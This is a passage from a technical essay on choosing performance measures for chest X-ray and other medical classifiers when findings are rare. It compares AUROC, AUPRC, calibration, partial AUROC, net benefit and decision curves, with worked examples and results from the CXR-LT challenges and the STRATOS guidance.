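The high Brier⁺ may reflect a failure on the minority class, as they conclude, but correct probabilities can produce the same result. If the classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated at 1% prevalence, it gives true cases an average probability of about 12%, so its Brier⁺ is above 0.75. The authors accept that a high Balanced Brier score can result from poor calibration, poor discrimination or both, and they leave separating the two to future work. The score also weights the positive and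 negative classes equally, which rewards probabilities that suit a population in which half of the radiographs show the finding. This makes it a doubtful measure of calibration in any other population.

### Reading AUPRC against prevalence

In the *European Radiology* version of *Class imbalance on medical image classification* (2024), Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues recommend three additional measures: AUPRC, an adjusted AUPRC and the Balanced Brier score. The same issue carried a commentary by the radiology researcher Merel Huisman, *When AUC-ROC and accuracy are not accurate* (2024). AUC-ROC and accuracy had been the main measures in nearly all of the papers with imbalanced test sets.

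AUPRC needs adjusting because it depends on prevalence even when the classifier stays the same. The invented classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 has roughly these values:

| Prevalence | AUPRC of a random ranking | AUPRC of the classifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.07 | 33 |

The AUPRC falls from 0.90 to 0.07 even though the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in every row. Dividing it by the chance level doesn't correct for this, because the ratio rises as the finding becomes rarer.

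This makes the 0.05 for edema harder to interpret. Edema appears in 2.1% of all ChestX-ray14 images. If the test set had the same share, 0.05 would be only 2.4 times the chance level, while the invented classifier would reach about 0.31. In that case, the network must have ranked many negatives at the top, and the AUROC of 0.91 would have hidden a real weakness.

However, the researchers kept only one image per patient. If patients with edema tend to have many radiographs, edema was rarer in the test set than in the full dataset. If its prevalence were 0.2%, an AUPRC of 0.05 would be close to the invented classifier's 0.07, and so about what one would expect from an AUROC of 0.91. An AUPRC of 0.05 can therefore result from a poor ranking or just from a very rare finding. In either case, a radiologist would face mostly false alarms, but only in the first would a better ranking be the obvious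 thing to ask the developers for.

An adjusted AUPRC deals with this by restating the result at a common prevalence. *CoCoScore*, a text-mining paper, adjusts all its AUPRC values to 10% positives so that datasets with different shares of positives can be compared. One way to make such an adjustment is to calculate PPV at each threshold from the sensitivity, specificity and chosen prevalence, then measure the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

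In the simulation, one threshold caught 50% of positives and flagged 16% of negatives. At 10% prevalence, 1,000 positives come with 9,000 negatives, so this threshold produces 500 true positives and 1,440 false positives, for a PPV of 26%. The PPV is the same whether the analyst measured the two rates on the balanced or the imbalanced data.

Once two findings are at the same prevalence, any difference in adjusted AUPRC comes from their ROC curves. The adjusted AUPRC is therefore suitable for comparing how well a model ranks images for edema and for effusion. It is less suitable for predicting false alarms at a given hospital, unless the chosen prevalence is the hospital's own. Mosquera and colleagues similarly argue that unadjusted AUPRC describes a real population only if the test set has the same prevalence as that population.

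### How the CXR-LT challenges rank their entries

The organisers of CXR-LT, a series of public competitions on chest X-ray classification, have put this view into practice. "LT" stands for "long-tailed", meaning that a few findings are common and many are rare. Of the three editions (2023, 2024 and 2026), the two most recent ranked entries by mean average precision (mAP), the average precision for each finding averaged over all findings. This gives a finding with a handful of positive images the same weight as a common one such as pleural effusion.

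In *CXR-LT 2024*, Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025) say they chose mAP because class imbalance can "heavily" inflate AUROC. They also state that mAP does not degrade under imbalance, but their results show that it depends strongly on which findings are in the test. The top four teams scored between 0.349 and 0.372 in 2023, and between 0.277 and 0.281 in 2024, after the organisers had added rare findings. On the 26 findings from 2023, the new top four scored between 0.370 and 0.373, so the models had not become worse.

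Similarly, one 2024 team's mAP was nearly twice as high on one task as on another, while its AUROC was slightly lower. On the main test set, with 40 findings, the team had an mAP of 0.277 and an AUROC of 0.849. On a smaller set with hand-checked labels and 26 findings, it had an mAP of 0.526 and an AUROC of 0.833.

In the 2026 edition, teams trained on about 143,000 Spanish radiographs. The main test covered 30 labels on 1,400 images that radiologists had reviewed. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, give the leaderboard, which includes these entries:

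| Place | mAP | AUROC | F1 score at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.926 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.919 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.883 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.500 | 0.034 |

The tenth entry ranked images no better than chance, so its mAP of 0.058 is about the average prevalence of the 30 labels. The third entry had the best F1 score despite its weaker ranking. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the threshold of 0.5, which happened to suit that model's scores better than the others'.

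The first two entries are almost level on AUROC but far apart on mAP, which a supporter of AUPRC could take as proof that AUROC misses something important. The later and fuller paper, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), shows that five of the 30 labels account for nearly all of the mAP gap: emphysema, hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), pneumothorax, subcutaneous emphysema and pneumoperitoneum. The runner-up was slightly ahead on common findings, with a mean of 0.736 against 0.734.

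For hydropneumothorax, the winner's average precision was 1.000 and the runner-up's was 0.013. Other teams scored 0.167, 0.009 and 0.008. These scores look like the result of a single positive image, for which average precision is one divided by the image's rank. The winner would then have ranked that image first, and the runner-up about 77th out of 1,400. Their AUROCs would be 1.00 and about 0.95.

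Ranking 76 false alarms above the one true case is a real failing, and average precision shows it more clearly than AUROC does. But if there was only one true case, this part of the winner's lead depended on one radiograph. The organisers' 95% confidence intervals for the two overall scores, 0.540 to 0.621 and 0.473 to 0.543, overlap slightly.

A second task in 2026 tested six findings for which the teams had no training labels. Relative to chance, the winning model did much better on bulla (an air pocket in the lung) than on scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine), even though its average precision was 0.640 for bulla and 0.878 for scoliosis. A random ranking would have scored 0.71 on scoliosis, which appeared in 71% of the 384 test images, and only 0.09 on bulla, which appeared in 9%. Dong and colleagues likewise warn about comparing the two hospitals in this task, because the prevalence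 of the findings differed greatly between them.

Calibration has had almost no influence on the rankings. Both recent editions report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over groups of images with similar scores. ECE did not count towards the 2024 ranking. The top four entries on the main task that year came fourth, sixth, eighth and seventh on ECE, respectively. On the hand-checked images, the entry with the best AUROC came third overall and tenth on ECE. In 2026, the organisers used ECE and the other secondary measures only to break ties in mAP.

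The 2026 values are also hard to believe. Dong and colleagues report an ECE of 0.920 for the winner and conclude that several entries were poorly calibrated. Most findings are absent from most images, so an average gap of 0.92 between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies would require nearly all the predictions to be above 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag almost every image and catch almost every case. But the winner caught an average of 30% of cases at that threshold.

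The organisers did not compute ECE in the usual sense. They may have compared each model's confidence in its answer, including a confident "no", with the frequency of positives, which would give about 0.9 for a model that correctly assigns low probabilities to rare findings. If the 2024 organisers used the same calculation, their calibration ranks are unreliable too.

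## The view that AUROC is sound at any prevalence

AUROC stays the same when a finding becomes rarer, even though a larger share of the model's alarms are then false. Some researchers consider this the main reason to use AUROC, while critics see it as a fault. The supporters argue that AUROC measures how well a model ranks radiographs, and that rarity alone doesn't make a ranking worse. Anyone who wants to know how many alarms will be false, they say, should measure that directly.

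Defenders of AUROC are arguing against the common belief that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. For *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, Matthew McDermott and colleagues used language models to screen more than 1.5 million papers, checked the results by hand, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The usual citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve, but not that the area under it is a better summary.

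*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to metrics, still warns that AUROC can be deceptive under severe class imbalance. This claim has been poorly cited, but that doesn't make it false.

### Adding negatives to a test set

Suppose a classifier ranks ten radiographs from highest score to lowest, and the two that show a pneumothorax come second and eighth. The higher-ranked positive outranks seven of the eight negatives and the lower-ranked one outranks two, so the AUROC is 9/16, or 0.5625. PPV is 1/2 at the first positive and 2/8 at the second, which gives an average precision of 0.375.

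There are different ways to make the finding rarer in this test set, and they have opposite effects:

| Test set | Prevalence | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten radiographs | 20% | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Every negative tripled | 7.7% | 0.56 | 0.175 |
| Eight negatives added at the bottom of the ranking | 11% | 0.78 | 0.375 |

Tripling the negatives changes the prevalence but not the kind of radiograph in either class. AUROC stays the same, but average precision falls by more than half. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, a paper on biological networks, reports the same pattern after tripling the negatives in a list of predictions.

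In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested this more thoroughly. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically.

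In another simulation, PPV at one point on the ROC curve fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99. Saito and Rehmsmeier took a similar drop as evidence that ROC analysis hides poor performance. Richardson and colleagues reply that nothing is hidden, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate PPV from the sensitivity and specificity at that point. The classifier is equally good in both datasets, and only the mix of cases differs.

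The last row of the table shows the limit of this defence. The eight extra negatives are easy cases that score below everything else, so they raise AUROC even though the classifier and the order of the original ten radiographs are unchanged. Richardson and colleagues found the same effect with a program that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. AUROC didn't change when they added negatives at random, but when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose and AUPRC stayed the same.

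They conclude that AUROC depends on the difficulty of the cases and not on imbalance itself. That is correct, but difficulty and imbalance can easily change together. If developers added radiographs of healthy young adults to a test set of hospital inpatients, pneumothorax would become rarer and AUROC would probably rise, even though the classifier would be no better at finding pneumothorax among inpatients.

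*Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* (Li, 2024) compared 18 measures across 156 data scenarios. AUROC varied least with prevalence, both in scoring individual models and in ranking them. Li held the relationships between the variables constant, so this result is close to what the definition of AUROC implies. Consistency is useful for comparing models across datasets, but a consistent measure can still omit information a hospital needs.

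An AUROC can also be unreliable because the test set contains few positives. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) used simulated datasets of different sizes to test whether errors in AUROC depend on the number of positives or on their share of the dataset. Minus's thesis, *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, concludes that AUROC is reliable for rare events if the total number of events is moderately large.

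When negatives far outnumber positives, the standard error for the invented classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 is about 0.05 with 10 positives and about 0.015 with 100. It makes little difference whether those positives are 5% of the test set or 0.1%.

### How AUROC and AUPRC weight false positives

McDermott and colleagues also compare the two measures mathematically. Their first theorem writes both as averages over the positives. For each positive, set the threshold at its score t. Let FPR(t) be the false positive rate, the share of negatives above that threshold, and let F(t) be the share of all radiographs that the classifier flags. Then, with π as the prevalence,

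AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / F(t)]

In the original ten radiographs, the positive in second place has one of the eight negatives above it, and a threshold at its score flags two of the ten radiographs. The positive in eighth place has six negatives above it, and a threshold there flags eight radiographs. The formulas give

AUROC = 1 − (1/8 + 6/8)/2 = 0.5625

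AUPRC = 1 − 0.8 × [(1/8)/0.2 + (6/8)/0.8]/2 = 0.375

AUROC gives both false positive rates the same weight. AUPRC divides each rate by the share of X-rays flagged at that threshold, so the rate at the higher-ranked positive has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the rate at the lower-ranked positive has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. False positives near the top of the ranking therefore lower AUPRC more than those further down.

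McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on how people will use the model, not on class imbalance. This goes slightly too far, because AUPRC's weighting depends on the share of images flagged, which varies with prevalence. AUPRC favours the top of the ranking at any prevalence, but much more strongly when the finding is rare. For the classifier with an AUROC of 0.90, AUPRC gives the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 20% of positives about 5 times as much weight as at the threshold that catches 80% when the classes are balanced, and about 29 times as much at 1% prevalence.

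### Correcting one mistake at a time

Their second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. A mistake, in their sense, is a negative placed directly above a positive, and correcting it means swapping the two. The ten radiographs contain two such mistakes:

| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at ranks 2 and 8 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| The higher positive moves up to rank 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
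| The lower positive moves up to rank 7 | 0.625 | 0.393 |

Each correction puts one more positive-negative pair in the right order, so each raises AUROC by 1/16. Average precision rises 14 times as much for the correction at the top as for the one near the bottom. According to the theorem, AUROC always rises by the same amount for each correction, while AUPRC always rises more for the higher-scoring one.

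The part about AUROC is exact, but AUPRC's greater weighting of improvements near the top of the list is a strong tendency with exceptions. Moving the k-th positive from rank r to rank r − 1 raises its PPV from k/r to k/(r − 1), a gain of k/[r(r − 1)]. This gain usually shrinks further down the list, but it can increase because k also grows. With positives at ranks 5, 6 and 8, moving the last one up adds 0.018 to average precision, while moving the first one up adds only 0.017. The proof doesn't account for such cases because it treats the share flagged as fixed, although the swap changes that too.

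McDermott and colleagues argue that when nobody has specified a use for the model, there is no reason to value correcting one mistake over another, so AUROC is the fairer measure. They also reject the complaint that AUROC gives flattering numbers, because a measure for comparing models should reward the right improvements, whatever its typical values. Raising every AUROC to a power greater than 1 would lower the numbers without improving the comparison.

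But equal weighting is also a choice. The critics point out that hospitals would never use many of the thresholds that AUROC covers. A developer who knows this knows something about how the model will be used, even without knowing exactly how harmful each type of error is.

### Patient groups with different prevalence

The third theorem is about fairness. Suppose that intensive care patients and outpatients share one ranking for pneumothorax, and that the finding is much rarer among outpatients. If the model's probabilities for outpatients are correct, the share of outpatients with a probability above some value τ is at most their prevalence divided by τ. At 1% prevalence, for example, no more than 2% of outpatients can have a probability above 50%. The top of the ranking will therefore consist mostly of intensive care patients, and improvements there raise AUPRC most.

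According to the theorem, as prevalence in one group approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only patients from the other group. A developer who selects models by AUPRC could therefore keep improving the ranking of intensive care patients while neglecting outpatients.

The theorem is a weaker proof of bias than it sounds. In a test set of fixed size, a group whose prevalence approaches zero eventually has no positives left. Its negatives all score near zero, so the remaining mistakes are in the other group, and improving AUROC would also mean correcting those mistakes. The theorem doesn't establish how far the two measures differ at a prevalence of 1% or 5%.

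McDermott and colleagues investigated that with simulated data. They created two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and an AUROC of about 0.85, then improved the ranking step by step, using either AUROC or AUPRC as the guide. They did this in two ways:

- Correcting single mistakes: With 200 cases per group, they made 50 corrections. The AUROC version picked mistakes at random, and the AUPRC version always picked the highest-scoring one.
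- Shuffling nearby scores: With 100 cases per group, they generated random reorderings that moved each case at most three places, kept the best one, and repeated this 25 times.

When AUPRC was the guide, the group with 5% prevalence improved much more than the group with 1% prevalence in both versions. In the shuffling version, the AUROC of the 1% group fell. When AUROC was the guide, both groups improved together.

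Correcting single mistakes is not an independent test, because always picking the highest-scoring mistake assumes the theorem's result. Shuffling is a better test, since a reordering can make the ranking worse as well as better. However, 100 cases at 1% prevalence contain about one positive, so the result for that group is based on very few positives, even averaged over 20 simulated datasets.

The same researchers then used four real datasets, all of them tables of numbers and categories:

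| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Prevalence by sex | Prevalence by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 30.1% and 10.7% | 24.6% and 12.2% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 52.0% and 39.4% | 55.4% and 42.3% |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | 96.0% and 95.0% | 96.5% and 77.2% |
| MIMIC | Death of an intensive care patient | 12.5% and 11.9% | 13.9% and 9.3% |

For each dataset they trained many models that favoured one group or the other to varying degrees. They then checked whether models with a higher overall AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more, and whether this link was stronger for overall AUPRC than for overall AUROC.

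The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, AUPRC favoured the higher-prevalence group more than AUROC did. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of this effect was 0.905. This supports the theory, but the comparisons come from four datasets, so they are not all independent.

None of these experiments used images. The lowest prevalence in any real group was 9.3%, and the largest ratio between groups was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations. Many chest X-ray findings are far rarer, so the effect could be larger there, but these data can't confirm it. The argument also concerns groups of patients within one ranking, so it does not apply to different findings in the CXR-LT challenges, where each finding has its own ranking.

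### Why rarity and cost are different things

Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when a finding is rare. They wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for medical research. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUROC among the measures that researchers should always report.

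Their main argument is that critics confuse class imbalance with the harm that errors cause. Imbalance is a property of the patients, while the harm of an error depends on the decision that follows the prediction. Two findings can each appear in 1% of radiographs even though missing one could be fatal and missing the other would hardly matter. Missed cases and false alarms can also differ greatly in harm when the classes are balanced. In the data Van Calster and colleagues use for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, 49% of the women had a malignant tumour. Yet the commonly recommended threshold of 10% implies that the benefit of operating appropriately on a malignant tumour is nine times the harm of unnecessary advanced surgery.

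In *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) examine three datasets with between 0.17% and 2.9% positives. They argue that AUROC can mask important differences between classifiers when false positives and false negatives have different costs. AUROC can also do this on balanced data, because it doesn't account for those costs at any prevalence.

Van Calster and colleagues object to AUPRC because it mixes ranking with usefulness without stating how much each kind of error matters. It also ignores true negatives. In the ten-radiograph example, average precision was 0.375 with or without eight more normal radiographs correctly ranked at the bottom. In medicine, sparing healthy patients further tests is usually part of a model's value. McDermott and colleagues, who also defend AUROC, don't accept the objection about true negatives. They point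 out that both measures can be written in terms of the false positive rate, so little can be concluded from a formula that leaves out one cell of the confusion matrix.

AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is also hard to remove. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level, dividing by it and rescaling the result to run from chance to perfection. None worked, because the effect of prevalence depends on the classifier. Recalculating PPV at a common prevalence does work, and the adjusted AUPRC is calculated this way.

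Another proposal, the precision-recall-gain curve, rescales both axes. *meval* (2025), a paper on a statistical toolbox, warns that the area under this curve is often undefined in small, very imbalanced samples. The calculation needs a starting point where sensitivity is no higher than the prevalence. If 5 of 1,000 radiographs are positive and the top-scoring one is among them, sensitivity starts at 20%, far above the prevalence of 0.5%.

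### Measuring only part of the ROC curve

For people who care mainly about the highest scores, Richardson and colleagues recommend the partial AUROC, which covers only the left part of the ROC curve, in their case up to a false positive rate of 10%. This measure distinguishes the two classifiers that Saito and Rehmsmeier constructed to have the same AUROC but different early retrieval, and it still doesn't change with prevalence.

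The partial AUROC also helped with the antibody data. A modern model had an AUROC of 0.89 and a simple baseline 0.87, while their AUPRCs were further apart, at 0.74 and 0.65. Class imbalance doesn't seem to explain the small gap in AUROC, because the modern model's AUROC didn't change when the researchers balanced the classes by random sampling. The modern model led the baseline by 0.07 on the partial AUROC.

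Van Calster and colleagues also reject partial AUROC. The tolerable false positive rate depends on prevalence, so a fixed limit is not based on the clinical decision. With a false positive rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%, a classifier produces about 1 false positive per true positive at 10% prevalence, 12 at 1%, and 62 at 0.2%. A limit of 10% could be too strict for one finding and far too lax for another. Partial AUROC is still reasonable for comparing how classifiers rank the highest-scoring images, provided nobody treats the limit as a clinical standard.

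### When only the highest scores matter

AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which is an advantage if nobody will act on the rest. McDermott and colleagues accept this, and they recommend AUPRC for a drug company choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. In that setting, false positives are costly, missed candidates are not, and there are no groups of people to treat fairly.

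In some medical uses, people act mainly on the highest scores. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes models that detect a rare heart rhythm condition in electrocardiograms. The researchers chose between models by average precision because people using a screening tool act on the top of the list, and they also reported AUROC. This reason would still hold if the condition were more common, as long as people followed up only the highest scores.

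If a missed case is the worst outcome in screening, the threshold has to be low, and the mistakes that matter most involve positives with low scores. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for this purpose. It is better suited than AUPRC, which gives those mistakes the least weight, but it gives them no extra weight. Sensitivity at an acceptable number of false alarms would be a more direct measure.

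A program that moves a few urgent chest radiographs to the front of the reading queue can use AUPRC, at least to choose between models on the same data. McDermott and colleagues would add a fairness condition, since the queue contains patients from groups with different prevalence. A program that clears normal radiographs without a radiologist depends on the low end of the ranking, so AUPRC would be a poor guide to its safety.

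### What neither side expects AUROC to show

Both sides accept that AUROC doesn't show how many flags will be true. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) reports AUROC to compare outcomes of different prevalence and average precision to show when a good AUROC goes with low precision among the top predictions. A defender of AUROC can therefore accept that most edema flags in ChestX-ray14 would be false without concluding that the AUROC of 0.91 for edema was wrong.

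AUROC also doesn't show whether the probabilities are correct or where to set the threshold. *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* gives an example from 17,018 patients hospitalized with COVID-19, of whom 9.5% needed kidney replacement therapy. A model for predicting this need had an AUROC of 0.928, but it identified only 37% of the patients who needed the therapy, and 46% of its flags were false. A lower threshold would have identified more of these patients but produced more false alarms, and the AUROC would still have been 0.928.

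Van Calster and colleagues add that no AUROC value is enough by itself to make a model useful, whether or not the classes are balanced. A hospital with a good treatment and a cheap follow-up test may benefit from a model with a modest AUROC, but even a model with an excellent AUROC may not help a hospital that has nothing to offer the patients it flags.

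## The view that a model should be judged by the decisions it supports

Hospitals use classifiers to decide who gets a CT scan, a chest drain or an earlier look from a radiologist. Some statisticians therefore argue that a model should be judged by whether acting on its output does patients more good than harm. They use AUROC and calibration to find out what is wrong with a model, but neither is enough to determine whether using it helps patients overall. To determine that, someone must state how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

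Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) proposed this idea for radiology in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, using data from a study of computer-assisted detection in CT scans of the colon. Their alternative to AUROC was net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives.

### From harms to a threshold

Suppose that a flag for pneumothorax leads to a CT scan. Let B be the benefit of scanning a patient who has the finding, and H the harm of scanning one who doesn't. Both compare scanning with not scanning, so B already includes the harm of missing the case. For a patient with probability p, the scan is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the decision threshold t, where

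t/(1 − t) = H/B

If the benefit of finding a pneumothorax is 19 times the harm of an unnecessary scan, the threshold probability t is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A doctor who chooses this threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary scans for each pneumothorax found.

Prevalence does not appear in this formula, so adjusting the threshold for prevalence makes sense only when the probabilities are uncorrected.

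Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries led to thresholds from 5% to 40% for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX. At 40%, a surgeon accepts three unnecessary advanced operations for every two necessary ones. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing a threshold by maximising a statistical measure such as the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For a well-calibrated model, the threshold that maximises this index is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, this means accepting 99 false positives for each true positive, however serious the finding is. The developers of CheXNeXt chose their thresholds by F1 score, which also doesn't include the consequences for the patient.

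### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale:

Net benefit = (true positives/N) − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

The invented classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 shows how much the probabilities matter. At 1% prevalence and a 5% threshold, 10,000 radiographs give these results:

| | Corrected probabilities | Uncorrected probabilities | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
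| True alarms | 50 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| False alarms | 343 | 7,560 | 9,900 | 0 |
| False alarms divided by 19 | 18 | 398 | 521 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 0.0032 | −0.030 | −0.042 | 0 |

With correct probabilities, the classifier has an AUROC of 0.90 and finds 50 of the 100 cases among 10,000 people. The harm from its false alarms offsets the benefit of finding 18 of those cases, which leaves 32 per 10,000, a net benefit of 0.0032. With the probabilities it learned from balanced training data, the classifier has the same AUROC and finds almost every case, but it sends 7,560 people for a needless scan. If the hospital weighs harms as the 5% threshold implies, it would do better not to use the classifier with these probabilities.

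A net benefit of 0.0032 is worth as much as finding 32 cases in 10,000 radiographs with no false alarms. That is one case per 315 radiographs, so a hospital can ask whether finding one case is worth the cost of running the software on that many. Net benefit cannot exceed the prevalence, which is 0.01 here. Some researchers divide by the prevalence to get a standardized net benefit, which is 0.32 for the corrected classifier. This makes populations easier to compare, but Van Calster and colleagues note that decision scientists object, because how common a condition is affects how useful a model for it can be.

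Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, connects net benefit to PPV. The formula above is the same as

Net benefit = (share flagged)/(1 − t) × (PPV − t)

A model is therefore better than flagging nobody exactly when its PPV is above the threshold. The corrected classifier has a PPV of 12.7% and the uncorrected one 1.3%, so at a 5% threshold the first has a positive net benefit and the second a negative one. A model is better than flagging everyone when the share of unflagged patients who have the finding is below the threshold. That share is 0.5% for the corrected classifier and 0.02% for the uncorrected one, both well below 5%.

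Hoessly's result gives critics of AUROC a standard for judging PPV. At a 5% threshold, a model breaks even when 95% of its alarms are false, so one with 87% false alarms would still be worth using. The same standard applies to the network whose edema flags in ChestX-ray14 would be about 95% false on average. Whether those flags are useful depends on the action they prompt. They would roughly break even at a 5% threshold and be worth having at 2%, which might suit a quick second look at the image.

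### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, next to the results of flagging everyone and flagging nobody. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, trace the method to a 2006 publication and say that confusion about it is still widespread. For the invented classifier at 1% prevalence, the curves pass through these points:

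| Threshold | False alarms accepted per true one | Corrected | Uncorrected | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.0064 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0050 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0032 | −0.030 | −0.042 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.0020 | −0.058 | −0.100 |

The uncorrected classifier's net benefit drops below zero at a threshold of about 1.1%, so anyone who would accept fewer than about 90 false alarms per true case is better off without it.

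Hoessly explains that overestimated probabilities do this damage by pushing low-risk patients over the threshold, which dilutes the flagged group, mostly at thresholds above the prevalence. Underestimated probabilities leave high-risk patients unflagged, which can make a model worse than flagging everyone, mostly at thresholds below the prevalence.

Researchers sometimes use the net benefit curve to choose a threshold, but the threshold has to come from the harms involved, such as the harm of an unnecessary liver operation. *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT* (2026) reports that net benefit was best at a threshold of about 0.5 and concludes that the model gives the greatest clinical advantage there. If the predicted probabilities are correct, however, net benefit can only fall as the threshold rises, because each false alarm counts for more.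 A real peak would therefore suggest miscalibration or chance. The reported peak may instead be in the model's lead over the two default strategies, which is largest where the threshold equals the prevalence.

### Measures that a wrong model can win

Van Calster and colleagues judge performance measures by two criteria. A measure should be proper, so that no wrong model can be expected to score better than the true probabilities. It should also have a clear focus, meaning that it either describes only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the harms of errors.

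They illustrate the first test with simulated patients whose true probabilities are known. The prevalence is 30% and the threshold 10%. They distort the true probabilities in several ways and average the results over 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients. These are four of the eleven models:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.231 |
| All log odds lowered by 1 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.210 |
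| Below 50%: divided by ten; the rest: moved close to 1 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.096 |
| Below 10%: divided by ten; the rest: moved close to 1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.231 |

The second model predicts only about half of the cases that occur, yet it scores higher than the true probabilities on both accuracy and F1. A 10% threshold accepts many false alarms because it treats a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. Accuracy and F1 ignore that weighting, so a model that raises fewer false alarms looks better on them. Its net benefit, however, is lower than the 0.227 from flagging everyone.

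The last model has the same net benefit at the 10% threshold as the true probabilities, because it puts each patient on the correct side of that threshold. Yet its probabilities are very inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.442 against 0.177 for the true ones. Van Calster and colleagues call measures such as net benefit at a single threshold semi-proper, because a wrong model can score as well as the true one but not better. AUROC is also semi-proper, while the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve its best expected value.

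Recalibrating ADNEX on real patients had a similar effect. At the 10% threshold, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, so a developer who used either metric would have rejected the recalibrated model. Net benefit, however, rose very slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. The original model had underestimated the risk, so recalibration moved more women above the threshold. The recalibrated model found about 13 more malignant tumours and flagged about 105 more benign ones. That is about eight extra false positives per extra malignant tumour found, slightly fewer than the nine that a 10% threshold allows.

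### The STRATOS recommendations

The STRATOS guidance published in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, applies two tests to 32 measures. Seventeen pass both, 14 pass one, and the F1 score passes neither.

F1 fails the first test because, as in the simulation, a wrong model can score higher than the true one at a clinically relevant threshold. It fails the second because it ignores true negatives, which gives some errors more weight than others without anyone having chosen those weights. Ferrer (2022) also points out in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that when two systems' errors have the same total weight, F1 is higher for the system that flags more patients, whether or not those flags are right. Suppose that 100 patients in 10,000 have a finding. One system finds 50 of them with 50 false alarms, and another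 finds 80 with 80 false alarms. Each makes 100 errors, but their F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.62. If the second system is preferred because missed cases are worse than false alarms, the measure should include a stated weight for missed cases.

AUPRC passes the first test and fails the second. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV each fail the first when reported alone. A model can raise its sensitivity just by overstating every probability, for example. Van Calster and colleagues allow them in pairs, as description. Their essential set for any medical prediction model is:

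- AUROC.
- A calibration plot, preferably smoothed.
- A measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve.
- A plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for patients with and without the condition.

For the uncorrected classifier, the calibration plot and the decision curve would show the problem that the AUROC of 0.90 doesn't.

Statisticians still disagree about whether to report uncertainty in net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for most measures but not for clinical utility, because they argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the best expected result. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty, for example with bootstrap bands. Hoessly's advice seems safer for rare findings, at least for readers deciding whether to collect more data, because a net benefit curve based on ten positive radiographs could easily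 change sign in the next sample.

### Expected cost

Ferrer recommends a different measure, expected cost, which adds up the errors instead of subtracting them from the successes:

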